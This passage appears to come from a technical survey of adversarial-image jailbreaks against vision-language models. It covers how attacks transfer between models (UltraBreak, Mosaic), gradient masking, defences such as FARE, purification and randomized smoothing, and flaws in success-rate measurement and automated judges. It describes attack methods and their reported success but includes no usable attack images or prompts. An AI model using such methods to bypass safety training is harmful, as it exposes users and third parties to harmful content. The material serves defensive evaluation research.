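$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\lVert w \rVert^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. If $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection, $R$ is positive half the time and negative half the time, and its average is zero. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is

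$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

Many language models with seven or eight billion parameters have $H = 4{,}096$, which gives $\sqrt{2/12{,}868}$, or about 0.012. On average, the attack moves the second network's output about 1.2% as much as the first network's, and half the time in the wrong direction. The chance that it has at least a tenth of its original effect is below three in a billion.

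By Gupta and colleagues' formula, the size of the effect falls only with the square root of $H$, so a representation four times as large halves it. They say the size falls exponentially, but that is true only of the chance of strong transfer. They also acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation.

### Classifiers, soft prompts and suffixes

The test on real networks used ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Changes to the pixels fooled the other classifiers about as often as the attacked one, or slightly less often. Changes to an internal layer worked on the attacked classifier but transferred far less, and neither making the changes larger nor using up to seven surrogate classifiers improved transfer. Attacks on the first layer sometimes transferred, possibly because the networks' representations were still similar there.

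The pixel attacks had large budgets, from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest budget lets the attack replace the whole picture, and even the smallest allows changes of 64 brightness levels. Changes that large could draw recognisable features of the target class, which any good classifier would detect. The experiment supports the distinction between inputs and representations, but it may therefore overstate how well subtle pixel changes transfer.

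Gupta and colleagues attacked language models with soft prompts, which are vectors placed in front of the request that don't have to match any word. They optimised 80 such vectors on one model and tried them on others with the same $H$. These attacks hardly ever transferred between independently developed models, but they transferred consistently between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that differed only in a short period of further training.

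The average cosine between two models' representations of the same text was above 0.9 for versions of the same model and below 0.05 for independent models. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), another measure of similarity, was above 0.99 for the versions but also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. CKA compares which inputs each model represents as similar to each other, and a rotation doesn't change that, though it does change the cosine. The two networks in the proof would have a CKA of exactly 1 even though the attack fails to transfer between them, so a high CKA doesn't guarantee that an attack on representations will transfer.

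Gupta and colleagues then optimised GCG suffixes on pairs of Prismatic VLMs and tested them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, and transfer tended to be stronger between VLMs with the same language model. The models received no image in this test, so it measures transfer between language models that VLM training has modified. By contrast, sharing a language model didn't help the image attacks of Schaeffer and colleagues transfer.

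### Where the analogy is weak

Gupta and colleagues treat pixel changes as input changes for classifiers but as representation changes for VLMs, even though pixels are an input to both. They argue that text is the natural input of a VLM, since the language model learned from text and an image reaches it only as extra vectors. This is plausible for models built from separate parts, but it doesn't follow from the proof. If two VLMs computed the same function of pixels and text, the first half of the proof would apply and image attacks would transfer perfectly.

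The proof also applies the same $\delta$ to both networks, which can process it differently. When two VLMs receive the same image, their encoders and projectors turn it into different vectors before it reaches the language model.

An experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggests that this second kind of mismatch matters more. They skipped the encoder and projector and directly optimised the vectors that enter the language model. These attacks transferred to other VLMs. When they ran ordinary images through the full models, no two VLMs had similar vectors after the projector, although models with the same type of language model had similar representations again by the last layer. It seems that the language models respond similarly to the same vectors, but different projectors turn the same image into different vectors. This agrees with the failed transfer to the sibling whose projector had an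 extra training stage.

The projector can't be the only obstacle, though. Gupta and colleagues note that Rando and colleagues found poor transfer in 2024 between early-fusion models, which process images and text together from the start instead of attaching a separate encoder to a finished language model. Gupta and colleagues didn't test such models themselves.

### A universal image that does transfer

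UltraBreak, Cui and colleagues' attack that rewards similar meaning instead of exact wording, comes closest to a counterexample. It optimises one universal image on one surrogate, Qwen2-VL-7B, without information about the target models. Like Schaeffer and colleagues, Cui and colleagues give no perturbation budget. They judge responses with a classifier from HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark.

The attack also rewords each request, so the image can't take credit for the whole effect. A test without the image separates the two. These are the success rates on AdvBench for models that played no part in the optimisation:

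| Target model | Original request | Reworded request | Reworded request with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

On LLaVA, nearly all of the effect comes from the new wording. The image makes a large difference on the other three models. One of these, GLM, comes from a different developer than the surrogate, so the image's effect transfers beyond the surrogate's model family.

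A lenient judge is unlikely to explain these results. Schaeffer and colleagues had stopped using a HarmBench classifier because it often disagreed with their own judgment, but Cui and colleagues also scored the answers with StrongREJECT, which rates how specific and convincing an answer is from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.02 without an attack to 0.55 on Qwen-VL-Chat, 0.27 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.19 on GLM.

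The experiments also show surrogate overfitting, in which an image depends on details of the surrogate that other models don't share. On SafeBench, removing UltraBreak's constraints on the image (the random transformations and the smoothness penalty) raised success on the surrogate but lowered the average on four other models from 71.8% to 52.0%. On AdvBench, success on Qwen2.5-VL fell from 35.8% to 2.3%. The requests had the same wording in both versions, so adding an optimised image to the reworded request isn't enough for reliable transfer.

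Cui and colleagues observe that the constraints produce shapes resembling letters, and suggest that many VLMs recognise these shapes because they learn to read text in images. If so, this fits Gupta and colleagues' explanation fairly well, since two projectors that map fine noise to different vectors could still map a letter to similar ones. Measuring how similar the projectors' output vectors are for constrained and unconstrained images would test this.

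Older methods still failed on other models in the same tests. An earlier attack that optimises an image and a text suffix together succeeded on 70.0% of AdvBench requests on the surrogate. On the other five open models it averaged 5.2%, slightly less than the 6.0% without any attack. The image-only attack of Qi and colleagues didn't transfer on AdvBench either, but it had also failed on the surrogate, so that result is little evidence about transfer.

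UltraBreak therefore contradicts the idea that universal images can't transfer between unrelated VLMs, but not the measurements of Schaeffer and colleagues, who used the usual loss, left the pixels largely unconstrained and didn't reword the requests. They also said that transferable attacks might exist and that finding them might require better constraints. To identify what caused the different results, someone would have to run UltraBreak on the Prismatic models with the original requests and the original judge.

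Model size also affected transfer, which generally improved with a larger surrogate and weakened with a larger target. Among closed commercial systems, the attack raised success somewhat on three smaller models but brought no real gain on two frontier models.

### Attacks that learn from the target

In other studies that report transfer, the attacker has more information. *Mosaic* (Lan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) optimises a separate image for each request on three open surrogate models, with a perturbation budget of 32/255. It also rewords the request, sends attempts to the target during the search, and stops when GPT-4o judges an answer harmful enough. Its results show what an attacker can achieve with repeated access to the target, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues tested finished images.

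Lan and colleagues do provide a useful comparison of surrogates. They use the term surrogate dependency for the advantage of optimising on a model from the target's own family:

| Surrogate | Success on LLaVA-1.6 | Success on Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Same family as the target | 56.0% | 66.4% |
| BLIP-2 | 51.2% | 56.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 48.5% | 55.8% |
| The other target's family | 51.4% | 56.7% |

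A matching surrogate adds only 5 to 11 percentage points to the success rate, and on each target the three unrelated surrogates give almost the same result. This could mean that most of the attack transfers, or that most of the successes come from the request and the starting picture, with the optimised changes contributing little. The comparison can't separate these explanations because it doesn't include success rates without optimisation. In a separate test on closed commercial models, leaving out the image optimisation lowered success by 25 to 28 percentage points, so the optimised image does seem to contribute in the full attack.

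Zhang and colleagues, who connect successful images by a curve of low loss, use the target's behaviour more directly. For each additional model they want the image to work on, they train two small classifiers on that model's past responses to jailbreak images. One predicts whether the model will answer, and the other whether the answer will be harmful. They then search the curve for images that both classifiers rate highly. The attacker doesn't need the target's weights but needs many examples of its behaviour, so these targets aren't unseen in Schaeffer and colleagues' sense. On two closed commercial models, the method beat an attack that writes the request into the picture by about 25 percentage points.

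He et al. attribute transfer to the objective instead. Their entropy attack could transfer even if very little of an image's effect carries over, because a small shift can reverse a near tie between continuations. But in that case, an image could appear to transfer well to models that were already close to answering and fail on a model that refuses with high confidence, even if it shifts the probabilities in both by the same amount.

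## When a stalled attack shows robustness and when it hides weakness

When an attack on a defended model fails, either no image within the perturbation budget makes the model comply, or such an image exists and the attack didn't find it. The loss curve can look equally flat in both cases. Finding one such image is enough to prove a weakness, but proving robustness requires ruling out every image within the budget. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 150,528 values in a small image can take up to 17 levels, which gives around $10^{185000}$ images, too many to test individually.

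Carlini and colleagues showed that the text attacks of 2023 failed on aligned language models even where brute force found inputs that worked. They concluded that a failed attack doesn't prove that a model will stay aligned, so evaluators have to test the attack as well as the model.

### Gradient masking

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 32 before the model receives it. Values from 80 to 111 all become 96. Moving a pixel from 100 to 101 doesn't change what the model receives, so the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the pixel at 100. Suppose also that the loss is 4 when the model receives 96 and 0 when it receives 128, which happens for values from 112 to 143. A budget of 32/255 allows values from 68 to 132, and 21 of those 65 values bring the loss to zero, so choosing at random would find one in about three tries on average.

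The rounding has removed the gradient but not the weakness, a problem called gradient masking. The measure $G$ from the discussion of step size, which estimates how far the loss could still fall, also fails here. It would be zero even though a nearby image has a lower loss.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can mask gradients. Rounding "shatters" gradients, leaving them missing or wrong. Random changes to the input make gradients stochastic, so a gradient computed for one random draw may not work for the next. Very long computations, such as passing an image repeatedly through a network that cleans it, can make gradients vanish or explode.

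"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences for image classifiers from one 2018 conference, all supposedly secure against white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and attacks designed for each defence broke six of them completely and one partially. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, did not appear to mask gradients. The version by Mądry and colleagues still classified 47% of small images correctly when attacks could change each pixel value by up to about 8/255 of its range.

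### Checking the search

A search without useful gradients tends to behave in recognisable ways. The first four checks below come from Athalye and colleagues, and the others are common in tests of vision models:

| Check | Result that suggests the search is failing |
|---|---|
| Raise the budget | Success doesn't rise |
| Remove the budget | The attack still fails on a task that some image must solve |
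| Take one large step instead of many small ones | The single step works better |
| Use random sampling or another attack without gradients | It succeeds where the gradient attack failed |
| Run more steps | Success keeps rising |
| Restart from other points | Later runs succeed where the first one failed |
| Change the loss | The new loss finds successes that the old one missed |

Running an attack for too few steps can make a model look robust when it isn't. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried to make LLaVA-1.5 produce one of six fixed strings, using 25 pictures for each. Its vision encoder was CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and it had no defence. With a perturbation limit of 2/255, Auto-PGD succeeded in 59.3% of cases after 500 steps and in all of them after 10,000. Stopping at 500 steps would have made an undefended model appear to resist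 about 41% of attacks.

Restarts can matter as much. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) tests a defence for CLIP that combines several randomly altered views of each picture. The attack left 85.2% of pet photographs correctly classified with one start and 54.9% with eight. Accuracy fell with each increase in the number of starts, so more restarts would probably lower it further.

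Schlarmann and colleagues also compared a single attack with a combination of attacks on OpenFlamingo, another VLM, fitted with one of their robust encoders. They scored the model's captions on how closely they matched human-written ones. The combination attacked several reference captions in turn, dropped images it had already attacked successfully, and used more precise arithmetic on the rest. At 2/255, the model scored 67.9 under the single attack and 30.4 under the combination, which took 40 minutes instead of five hours.

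*Robust CLIP* covers only some of these checks, while *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) covers more of them for one family of encoders. Large enough perturbation budgets reduced robustness to zero, and more iterations made little difference. Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and uses no gradients, didn't improve on the gradient attack. This last result is the weakest evidence, because a search without gradients over so many pixels normally does worse anyway. An evaluator learns much more when Square Attack beats the gradient attack.

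The budget checks are harder to interpret for jailbreaks. A classifier can always be fooled once the budget is large enough, because the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. But there may be no picture that makes a VLM answer a particular harmful request, so masked gradients aren't necessarily the reason an attack with an unlimited budget succeeds less than 100% of the time.

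If an attack's success rate falls as its budget grows, the search is missing images that work better, because any image allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) ran the visual attack of Qi and colleagues on an undefended LLaVA with about 1,200 prompts. They counted 573 toxic replies at a budget of 16/255, 503 at 64/255 and 541 at 128/255.

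Masked gradients are an unlikely cause on an undefended model. A mismatch between the loss and the judge is more plausible. Comparing the lowest loss reached at each budget would help to distinguish these explanations. If that loss keeps falling while success drops, the problem is the objective. If it rises, the search is failing to minimize it.

Even passing every check doesn't prove that a defence is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the five signs listed by Athalye and colleagues as a sufficient test, although some cases of masking don't show them. They are mainly concerned with defences that add random noise.

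On photographs of textures, the defence that combines random views kept 37.8% accuracy against an attack with eight restarts, but only 28.7% against one that averaged its gradient over four random draws. If both attacks used the same budget, the attack with restarts missed part of the weakness. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* concludes that masking doesn't explain the defence's gains, because the defence still beat a rival by 16 points. But masking could still account for some of its score, and four draws may be too few to average out the randomness.

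### Encoders that resist small changes

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop. A short PGD search finds a harmful change to each training image, and the training step then adjusts the weights so that the model handles the changed image correctly. Schlarmann and colleagues apply this to CLIP in a method called FARE, which needs no labels:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{x}\ \max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \lVert \phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\rVert^2$$

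Here $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original encoder, $\phi$ is the new one, and $z$ is any image within the budget around the unchanged image $x$. The new encoder should give $z$ the same vector that the original encoder gives $x$. Unchanged images then keep nearly the same vectors, so the new encoder can replace the original in a trained VLM without retraining the projector or language model. The fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

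An attack at 4/255 could move the original encoder's vectors by an average squared distance of 904. For FARE trained at that budget, the distance from the original vectors was 82 under attack and 48 without one. For TeCoA, an older method that trains on class labels, the distance was 293 even on unchanged pictures, which helps explain why it harms a VLM's ordinary performance more.

With FARE, LLaVA's caption score on ordinary photographs fell from 115.5 to 102.4, and its accuracy on questions about text in pictures fell from 37.1% to 27.6%. Attacks that tried to force a fixed string failed in all 150 attempts, even with 10,000 steps, whereas all 150 had worked on the original encoder. However, a different kind of attack, at 4/255, still reduced FARE's caption score by 60%, to 40.9, compared with 3.1 for the original encoder under attack.

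Schlarmann and colleagues also ran the jailbreak of Qi and colleagues, with one image for each encoder and budget. The table gives the number of harmful answers to 40 requests:

| Perturbation budget | Original CLIP | FARE |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 |

With FARE, the attack had little success until the perturbation budget reached 64/255, sixteen times the training budget. The rise in success there is a good sign, because it means that gradients through FARE can still lead to working adversarial images. But the searches at 16/255 and 32/255 may have missed some of these images, and Schlarmann and colleagues warn that the test might overestimate robustness.

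Later work tries to lose less ordinary accuracy or withstand stronger attacks. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses text of higher quality than class names to guide the fine-tuning of CLIP. Malik and colleagues instead take an encoder that had adversarial training from the start, on a web-scale collection of captioned pictures, and build a LLaVA model around it. They tested at 8/255, with 500 pictures from each dataset. The weaker attack runs Auto-PGD for 100 steps against one reference answer, and the stronger one resembles the combination used by Schlarmann and colleagues:

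| Encoder | Captions, no attack | Captions, weaker attack | Captions, stronger attack | Questions, no attack | Questions, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Web-scale adversarial training | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

Switching from the weaker to the stronger attack cut FARE's caption score by two thirds but the newer encoder's by only about a third. The newer encoder scored 1.6 times as high as FARE under the weaker attack and 3.2 times as high under the stronger one, so a weak attack can hide how much two defences differ.

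Adding an ordinary encoder can undo the protection. When Malik and colleagues paired another robust encoder with the original CLIP, its average score at 8/255 fell from 43.5 to 8.0. An attacker evidently needs to corrupt only one of the two streams of image vectors.

### Adversarial training of the whole model

Malik and colleagues also extended adversarial training to the rest of the VLM. During instruction tuning, they attacked each image with three PGD steps at 4/255 and updated the projector and language model while keeping the robust encoder fixed. Under the stronger attack, question accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.2%, with gains on all four question sets, and the caption score rose from 41.6 to 43.5. The caption gain is less certain because changing the number of training PGD steps moved that score between 42.1 and 43.5. Without an attack, the caption score fell by four points and question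 accuracy by 2.4.

The same training failed on a VLM with the original CLIP encoder. Its caption score on clean images dropped from 100.3 to 54.8, and its score under the stronger attack was zero. Malik and colleagues conclude that the training needs a robust encoder to work. This makes sense for captions, since a language model can't describe image content that has disappeared from the encoder's output.

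Refusing a harmful request requires much less information about the picture, so this result doesn't rule out training the rest of the model against jailbreaks. *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) concentrates on the projector to save computation and optimises against image and text attacks together. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) also trains against jailbreaks and tests its model with existing attacks, including GCG and the visual attack of Qi and colleagues. Testing with published attacks at their original settings is a useful minimum, but an attacker targeting this model could choose another loss or run the attack for longer.

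The models of Malik and colleagues had no training against jailbreaks but still produced fewer toxic replies. With perturbations of up to 16/255, the model with the original CLIP produced 573 toxic replies, compared with 274 with FARE, 217 with the newer encoder and 196 after adversarial training of the whole VLM. At 128/255, the model with FARE produced 626, more than the undefended model, while the one with the newer encoder produced 271 and the adversarially trained VLM produced 261. Malik and colleagues give no count for unattacked pictures, so the prompts alone may have caused some of these replies.

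### Changing the image before the model receives it

Other defences leave the model unchanged and try to destroy the adversarial changes in the input. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and resizing blends or shifts pixels. Purification typically adds noise to the picture, then uses an image generator to reconstruct a clean version. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists several such methods for VLMs, including SmoothVLM, which uses random smoothing, and BlueSuffix, which purifies both image and text.

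These defences often work well against images optimised without them, but an adaptive attacker includes the defence in the search and looks for an image that survives it. Athalye and colleagues broke defences this way, including one that used image transformations such as compression and another that used random resizing, and accuracy under attack fell to 0% for both. Defences that restore attention or delete near-duplicate images need adaptive tests too.

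Malik and colleagues tested random noise as a defense against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Adding noise to each image raised an undefended LLaVA's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of robust models, and only slightly lowered its scores on ordinary images. The improvement held against an attack that averaged its loss over many noisy copies. But they acknowledge that it doesn't extend to fully adaptive white-box attackers, so even a test that accounted for the noise overestimated the protection.

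Their measurements help explain why noise works. Adding it raised the cosine similarity between the vectors of an attacked picture and those of the original from 0.53 to 0.71. With their robust model, the similarity was already about 0.95, so noise could do little to improve it.

Several recent defences for CLIP look better than adversarial training on paper. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) proposes a counterattack, which changes the incoming image again to undo the attacker's work. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) develops the idea and reports these results for one set of photographs, under a ten-step attack at 4/255:

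| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 0.04% |
| FARE | 89.1% | 17.7% |
| Original counterattack | 96.0% | 51.9% |
| Diversified counterattack | 95.8% | 69.2% |

Ten attack steps broke the undefended model but may not be enough to break the defended one. A counterattack is a small optimisation that runs before the model classifies the image, and Athalye and colleagues warn that gradients through such loops can become useless. High accuracy with almost no downside is therefore a reason to test the defence with an attack that includes the counterattack.

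*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) adjusts the strength of its correction to each image. It reports stable accuracy under ten-step PGD at budgets from 1/255 to 32/255, while the accuracy of earlier defences falls sharply, as one would expect. Accuracy that barely changes when the budget grows 32-fold could mean that the correction works, but it is also a warning sign of gradient masking. Testing with more steps or an adaptive attack would help to tell which.

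*ATAC* (2025) reports that averaging predictions over several altered views of a picture gives only limited protection. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) tests its purification defence against an adaptive attack, which makes its evidence more relevant to an attacker who knows of the defence. Such tests often reveal weaknesses that earlier evaluations missed. For example, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

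### Guarantees that don't depend on an attack

Randomized smoothing can rule out a successful image without searching for one. The defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each and takes the most common verdict. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the verdict has a probability of at least $p$, it can't change as long as the attacker's change to the image is shorter than

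$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and length means the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. The guarantee covers the whole smoothed system and holds whatever method the attacker uses.

In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a second classifier to compare a VLM's replies, because a VLM produces text instead of a single label. Their robustness guarantee requires a limit on how often that classifier is wrong. Each noisy sample requires another reply from the VLM, but they find that a hundredth to a thousandth of the usual number of samples can suffice with little loss.

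The guaranteed distances are short compared with the budgets of most jailbreaks. With pixel values from 0 to 1, noise of 0.25 and a probability of 0.9 give $R = 0.32$. Changing all 150,528 values by one brightness level is a distance of 1.52, so the guarantee covers a uniform change of only about a fifth of a level. More noise extends the guaranteed distance but makes the picture harder for the model to recognise. The guarantee also applies only around one starting picture, so it offers little protection against a user who can submit any image.

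## What success rates and compute costs measure

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the attack, the requests tested, the number of answers the attacker samples for each request, and the judge's criterion for success. The same attack can therefore score twice as high in one paper as in another.

### More than one try

If an attack works 30% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of three works is $1 - 0.7^3$, or 66%. The attack hasn't improved. For $n$ requests, where $p_i$ is the chance of success on request $i$ in one try, the success rate after $K$ tries is

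$$\text{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-(1-p_i)^K\right)$$

This number depends on how the $p_i$ vary across requests, not just on their average. Three tries give 66% if every request has a 30% chance on each try, but only 30% if 30% of the requests always work and the rest never do.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) drew 49 answers from Llama 2 chat models to each of 100 harmful requests, at many sampling settings. Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose improbable tokens more often, left the success rate for a single answer near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of practically none. A request with a 5% chance of success per answer has a 92% chance of at least one success in 49.

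In a published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat, an attack that only varies the sampling settings scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The first attack had 392 answers per request to choose from, while GCG had one. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries would be 98%.

Repeating a request unchanged is a surprisingly strong baseline. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study with about 50 tries per request, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on this model, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little.

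Studies of VLMs also differ in how they count tries. Azulay and colleagues count a success if any of five answers complies, which would turn a 10% chance per answer into 41%. Trying several images on each request, as MLAI does, raises the success rate in the same way.

Success rates based on single answers are noisy. Schaeffer and colleagues found that random sampling alone moved success rates by 10 percentage points in either direction on many VLMs, even without an adversarial image. Published error margins may not cover all the noise. On 100 requests, Li and colleagues report 92.0% ± 2.7 for their attention-based attack and 61.0% ± 4.9 for the ordinary one. These margins match the standard error for 100 independent requests, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/100}$, so they leave out the variation from optimising another image.

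### What judges get wrong

Let $\alpha$ be the true share of harmful answers. If the judge flags a share TPR of the harmful answers and a share FPR of the harmless ones, the expected success rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose two models both give harmful answers half the time, and a judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. For model A, the judge flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful answers is 46%. For model B, it flags 90% of harmful answers and 30% of harmless ones, so the measured rate is 60%. Model B looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers.

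An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the formula for $\alpha$. Estimating those rates requires labelling some answers by hand for each model and attack, because the rates can change with either. Solving for $\alpha$ also requires a judge that does better than chance, since otherwise TPR and FPR are equal and the measured rate doesn't depend on $\alpha$.

Repeated attempts make a false success more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and the model refuses a request all 50 times, the judge will still flag at least one answer about 40% of the time.

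*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four text models under five attacks. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were often about as accurate as random guessing. One widely used classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% on answers from Llama 3.1 8B to unmodified requests.

For these figures, people labelled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. That leaves out nearly all plain refusals, so the figures don't show that judges are wrong about half of all answers. Suppose a judge is right about 99% of plain refusals and 55% of other answers. If nine in ten answers are plain refusals, its overall accuracy is about 95%. A judge can therefore agree well with people on a typical test set and still be unreliable on the answers that determine a success rate.

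The study corrects for false positives by multiplying each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. In one comparison, an attack called Best-of-N, which tries many randomly altered versions of a request, had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The correction can be too severe when an attack produces several flagged answers to the same request. At a precision of 30%, one flagged answer has a 30% chance of being a real success, but five independent ones have an 83% chance of including at least one. The study therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers per request. The correction can't account for harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled those.

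Other studies find that judges mostly agree. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) rescored GPT-4o answers with a second judge, using the same scoring instructions and threshold. The main attack's success rate fell only from 82.02% to 81.13%, and the ranking of attacks stayed essentially the same. Azulay and colleagues' three judges agreed unanimously in 84.3% of 3,975 runs. Only 3.8% of their disagreements were between refusal and compliance. More often, they disagreed about whether to classify an answer as a misunderstanding of the task.

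But judges can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports several kinds of request for which the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently contradicted the human labels.

### Why published baselines disagree

The HKVE paper by Hao and colleagues and *Seeing No Evil* by Li and colleagues both test older attacks on MM-SafetyBench, and both use a model called Beaver-dam-7B as the judge. Their results are far apart:

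| Attack | Target | HKVE paper | *Seeing No Evil* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | 57.03% (13B) | 30.00% (7B) |
| Qi and colleagues | Qwen-VL | 42.56% | 26.55% |
| Ying and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | 64.83% (13B) | 45.83% (7B) |
| Ying and colleagues | Qwen-VL | 54.57% | 1.73% |

The different sizes of LLaVA are an obvious suspect, but the scores for individual categories point elsewhere. Here are averages for LLaVA over two groups of categories:

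| Categories | HKVE paper, no attack | HKVE paper, Qi and colleagues' attack | *Seeing No Evil*, Qi and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight on crime, hate, privacy and similar harms | 13.1% | 39.3% | 29.8% |
| Five on politics, government, law, finance and health | 82.0% | 85.5% | 30.9% |

The five categories in the second row account for 78% of the gap between the two papers. In the HKVE paper, LLaVA "fails" on them 82% of the time with no attack, so a weaker attack can't explain the other paper's rate of 31%.

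Different success criteria probably explain the gap between Hao and colleagues' results and Li and colleagues' results. For legal, financial and health questions, Hao and colleagues had the judge check mainly whether the answer included a disclaimer or risk warning. For the two political categories, the judge checked whether the model avoided politics. A sensible answer about investing can therefore count as a jailbreak if it lacks a warning, which would explain why financial advice scored 83.23% on LLaVA without an attack. Li and colleagues don't describe special criteria for these categories. If they asked the judge only whether an answer was harmful, most such answers would count as safe.

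A judge model can give very different results when the criteria change. In *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, two different judges gave nearly the same results under identical instructions.

The choice of requests can also make a success rate misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests and found that it included questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A high success rate on such requests isn't evidence that a model is unsafe.

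On the eight categories of clearer harms, the two papers differ by about ten points. Model size may explain part of this. Li and colleagues also stopped the baseline after 2,000 steps, but Hao and colleagues found that it needed 3,500 to 4,000 to level off. Li and colleagues' 100-token limit on answers could also hide harmful content that comes later.

In their earlier MLAI paper, Hao and colleagues reported a similar figure, 58.83%, for Qi and colleagues' attack on a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. This isn't independent confirmation, because the two papers share several authors and use similar criteria.

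The gap in results for Ying and colleagues' attack on Qwen-VL has a different explanation, because it appears in every category. On the eight clearer harms, the attack averages 31.7% in the HKVE paper and 1.4% in *Seeing No Evil*. Li and colleagues used finished images supplied by Ying and colleagues instead of rerunning the attack, and they attribute the low score to images that suit only particular models. They also don't mention rewriting the text requests, which is half of the original attack.

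Resizing could also have damaged the images. In another test by Li and colleagues, shrinking their own images by a tenth and enlarging them again cut success on Qwen-VL from 92% to 10%. Saving them as high-quality JPEG files cut it to 6%. Qwen-VL takes images of 448 by 448 pixels, LLaVA-1.5 336 by 336 and MiniGPT-4 224 by 224, so an image made for either of the other two would need resizing for Qwen-VL. The 1.73% therefore measures how well certain finished images transfer, while the 54.57% presumably measures an attack optimised on Qwen-VL itself.

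Figures within one paper can conflict. The main text of *Seeing No Evil* gives transfer rates of 52.0% on GPT-4o, 39.6% on Claude 3.5 and 54.8% on Gemini 1.5, but the averages in its appendix are 17.0%, 29.6% and 34.8%.

Outsiders have trouble checking results on closed models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left such models out because companies change or withdraw them without notice, and because submitting harmful requests often led to suspended accounts.

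The choice of no-attack baseline also affects how effective an attack appears. In the MLAI experiments, adding a blank picture raised success substantially over text alone. Some of an adversarial image's gain over a text-only request may therefore come from the presence of a picture rather than from the optimisation. Comparing the adversarial image with its unmodified starting picture avoids this.

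### Counting the computation

Papers usually describe the cost of an attack by its number of steps, but one step can involve very different amounts of work. A better estimate is

$$C = R\,S\,B\,(n_f c_f + n_b c_b) + A\,(c_g + c_j)$$

Here $R$ is the number of starts, $S$ the number of steps per start and $B$ the number of requests per step. For each request, a step makes $n_f$ forward passes and $n_b$ backward passes. Each forward pass takes $c_f$ compute and each backward pass takes $c_b$. The attack generates $A$ answers, each of which takes $c_g$ compute to generate and $c_j$ to judge.

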